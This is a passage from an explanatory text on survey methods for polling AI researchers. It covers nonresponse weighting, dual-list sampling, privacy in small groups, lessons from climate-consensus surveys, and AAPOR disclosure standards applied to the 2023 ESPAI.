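*Weighting* counts some answers more heavily to make up for groups that replied less often. Suppose a team invites all 1,000 people on a list, 800 academics and 200 company researchers. Of these, 160 academics and 20 company researchers reply. As before, 30% of the academics who reply (48 people) and 60% of the company researchers who reply (12 people) hold the view.

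- Without weights, the result is 60 out of 180, or 33%.
- Each academic who replied stands for 800/160 = 5 people on the list, and each company researcher for 200/20 = 10.
- With weights, the result is (48 × 5 + 12 × 10) / 1,000 = 36%, the correct figure for the list.

Weighting answers unequally reduces precision somewhat. The 180 weighted answers are about as informative as 167 unweighted ones, and if two company researchers changed their answers, the result would move by two points.

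Real surveys weight on several traits at once. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), the researchers knew the field, publication rate, citations, academic age and previous AI use of everyone they had contacted, including the people who did not reply. They used these traits to estimate each person's chance of responding, separately for each field, and then weighted the respondents to resemble the whole contacted group. They report their main result with and without the weights, so readers can see how much the weighting changes it.

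Weighting responses by recorded traits assumes that people who replied think like people with the same traits who did not. Thomas Dietterich declined to take ESPAI because he disliked its questions. Weighting by seniority would give more weight to other senior academics, all of whom had been willing to answer those questions.

Weighting also requires a reliable description of the population. Pew had one for American adults but not for AI experts, so it left the expert answers unweighted and said they represent only the people who responded. It compiled its own list of 8,377 authors and presenters from 21 conferences, found addresses for 7,933 of them and received 1,013 usable responses.

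The lack of weights matters because the experts' views differed by gender. Pew Research Center found that 63% of the men and 36% of the women expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years. The combined figure would be about 58% if women were 20% of respondents and about 52% if they were 40%. Pew had sought out women and minorities, for example by including meetings of groups such as Women in Machine Learning. That produced enough women to report on separately, but Pew had no benchmark for weighting them back to their actual share of experts, as it did for the adults it oversampled.

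Pew could have weighted the answers by conference or type of employer to match its own list. The results would then have described the people on that list, a narrower group than American AI experts but a more clearly defined one than whoever replied. Pew's stated margin of error, 3.1 points, is the usual one for a random sample of 1,013. It does not account for any difference between those respondents and the 87% of invitees who are not in the results.

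### Counting people who are on two lists

A team that wants both conference authors and lab staff may have to draw from two lists, and some people will be on both. Suppose one list has 900 conference authors, the other has 200 lab researchers, and 100 people are on both, so there are 1,000 different people in total. The team surveys a tenth of the conference list and half of the lab list, and everyone surveyed replies.

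| Group | People | Share who hold a view | Answers through the conference list | Answers through the lab list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference list only | 800 | 20% | 80 | 0 |
| Both lists | 100 | 50% | 10 | 50 |
| Lab list only | 100 | 60% | 0 | 50 |

The true share is (160 + 50 + 60) / 1,000 = 27%. Pooling the 190 answers gives 76/190, or 40%, because lab researchers had five times the chance of selection. Giving each answer from the conference list a weight of 10 and each answer from the lab list a weight of 2 lowers the estimate to 320/1,100, or 29%. This is still too high because it counts the 100 people on both lists twice. Halving the weights for people on both lists, to 5 and 1, gives 270/1,000, the correct 27%.

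Müller and Bostrom made no such adjustment for the people who belonged to more than one of their four groups.

The statistician Sharon Lohr (2021) describes several alternatives to an even split, all of which give each person on both lists a total weight of one. A team can ignore these people on one list, or give more weight to the list that produced more answers. In the example, that is the lab list, which reached 50 of these people while the conference list reached 10.

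Surveys of AI researchers would also break some of the assumptions that Lohr lists for the classic version of the method. It assumes that everyone selected responds, but large AI surveys have response rates of 4% to 20%, so each list would first need its own weights for nonresponse. It also assumes that the two lists together cover the whole population and that the team knows which lists each respondent is on.

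Mistakes about who is on which list may have little effect on the estimate. If half of the 50 conference authors reached through the lab list forgot to mention their papers, the team would give those 25 people double the correct weight, and the estimate would be 27.6% instead of 27%. Statisticians have developed corrections for larger errors, including the one in *A method to correct for frame membership error in dual frame estimators*.

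### Getting a list of lab researchers

Researchers at frontier labs are harder to sample because only the labs have full lists of them. A survey team could collect names from papers and professional profiles, but it would miss people who have neither.

A lab could forward the invitation without revealing any names, as the AAAI did when it sent Etzioni's question to its fellows. Some employees might then doubt that their answers were anonymous. A lab could also refuse, or tell its staff not to answer questions that touch on unreleased models. If one large lab refused, the results would describe only the labs that agreed. An employer that wants replies can get many of them, as Anthropic did when 1,334 people answered its internal poll.

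Small groups also create a privacy problem. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), a professional body for pollsters, revised *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) in June. Its members promise not to release anything that could identify participants, alone or in combination with other available information, and the new text mentions the use of AI to identify them. Suppose a team surveys 40 lab researchers and publishes a data file that sorts them by two genders, four regions and three career stages. That makes 24 combinations, so some researchers would probably be the only person in theirs, and a colleague could recognize them.

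Averages can reveal individual answers too. If ten people at a lab give extinction a mean probability of 20%, and the nine men average 15%, the one woman must have answered 65% (10 × 20 − 9 × 15). A team can avoid this by merging small groups or leaving out some breakdowns, but readers then learn less about the people they most want to hear from.

### Who counted as a climate expert

Climate researchers have faced the question of who counts as an expert for longer than AI researchers have. In 2009 Peter Doran and Maggie Zimmerman published a survey that asked Earth scientists whether humans were causing global warming. According to Skeptical Science's *It’s settled*, 47% of economic geologists agreed, as did 64% of meteorologists, 82% of all the Earth scientists and 97% of publishing climate scientists. (Monash Lens (2021) puts the figure for all Earth scientists at 80%.) The same survey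 could therefore have supported a headline of 47% or 97%, depending on who counted as an expert.

Richard Tol used the figures for the less specialized groups to argue that a well-known estimate of 97% agreement was unusually high. In reply, *Consensus on consensus* (2016) combined six independent studies and put agreement among *publishing climate scientists* at 90% to 100%. The two sides disagreed more about whose answers to count than about the survey results. Readers could judge the dispute because the 2009 survey had reported each group separately.

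Myers, Doran and colleagues (2021), in *Consensus revisited*, report a similar survey from 2019. Agreement ranged from 91% to 100% and generally rose with expertise. Myers and colleagues also checked respondents' climate expertise independently instead of relying only on their own descriptions. Of the 153 experts they confirmed, all but two agreed, including everyone who had published at least 20 papers on climate change in the previous five years. The definition of an expert mattered much less than in 2009 because scientists outside the specialty had largely come to agree. Among meteorologists, for instance, agreement had risen from 64% to 91%.

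Surveys of AI researchers can't simply copy the rule of counting the most specialized group. Doran and Zimmerman asked about the cause of warming that was already happening, and a climate paper is good evidence that its author has studied that subject. An AI paper is much weaker evidence that its author knows when machines will match people, and specialists in AI's long-term effects may have chosen that work because they were already worried. Some climate scientists may also have chosen their field out of concern, but others can check their conclusions against temperature records, while nobody can yet check a forecast for 2060.

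AI survey teams can still copy the practice of reporting each group separately. They could give results for all authors, for those who have thought a lot about the question and for those at frontier labs, and let readers decide whose answers to count.

### What a survey report should disclose

When AAPOR members release survey results, they must publish, among other things, the rule that defines the population, the list they sampled from and any part of the population it does not cover, how they recruited people and whether they paid them, the dates, the number of responses from each list, and the weights. On weighting, AAPOR's 2021 *Disclosure Standards* required researchers only to explain how they had calculated their weights. Since June 2026, they must also say if they used no weights and explain how any weights account for combining several lists. Within 30 days of a request, they must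 also supply the number of people behind each subgroup result and enough detail about the invitations to calculate a response rate.

The code doesn't require response rates by group, but they are especially useful for AI surveys, where senior researchers and people in industry reply less often than others. The table applies AAPOR's main items, plus the numbers for each group, to the 2023 ESPAI as Grace and colleagues describe it.

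| Item | 2023 ESPAI |
|---|---|
| The list | Given: six named venues, about 21,800 names, 20,066 addresses |
| Inclusion rule | Given: published at any of the venues |
| Date range | Given: papers from 2022, invitations from October 11, 2023, survey closed October 24 |
| Who the list leaves out | Not discussed, though the introduction calls the respondents "AI researchers" |
| Numbers contacted and answering, by group | Totals given, but only relative rates for gender, region, citations and industry |
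| Results by group | Given for several questions, some without the number of people in each group |
| Weights | None reported, and no statement that the answers are unweighted |

This is a good record by the standards of AI surveys. Grace and colleagues also name their funders, print a typical invitation and link to the full questionnaire and the anonymized data. Their paper appeared in October 2025, before AAPOR began to require a statement about missing weights. Their account of discarded answers is slightly inconsistent, because they report in one place that 206 people gave probabilities that fell over time and in another that 196 did.

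The biggest gap is that the paper reports how many of the people who opened the survey had published at NeurIPS or ICML, but not how many of the people contacted had. The team built its list from the venues' papers, so it could easily have added that count, which would have let readers compare response rates between venues.

Data on employers take more work to collect, because someone has to look people up one at a time. The team did this for its samples of respondents and nonrespondents but published only the ratio for people in industry (61%), not the counts that outsiders need to calculate weights. The size of the correction depends on those counts. Suppose people in industry differed from everyone else by 20 points on some question. Weighting would move the overall result by 0.7 points if they were 10% of the nonrespondents, and by 2 points if they were 30%.
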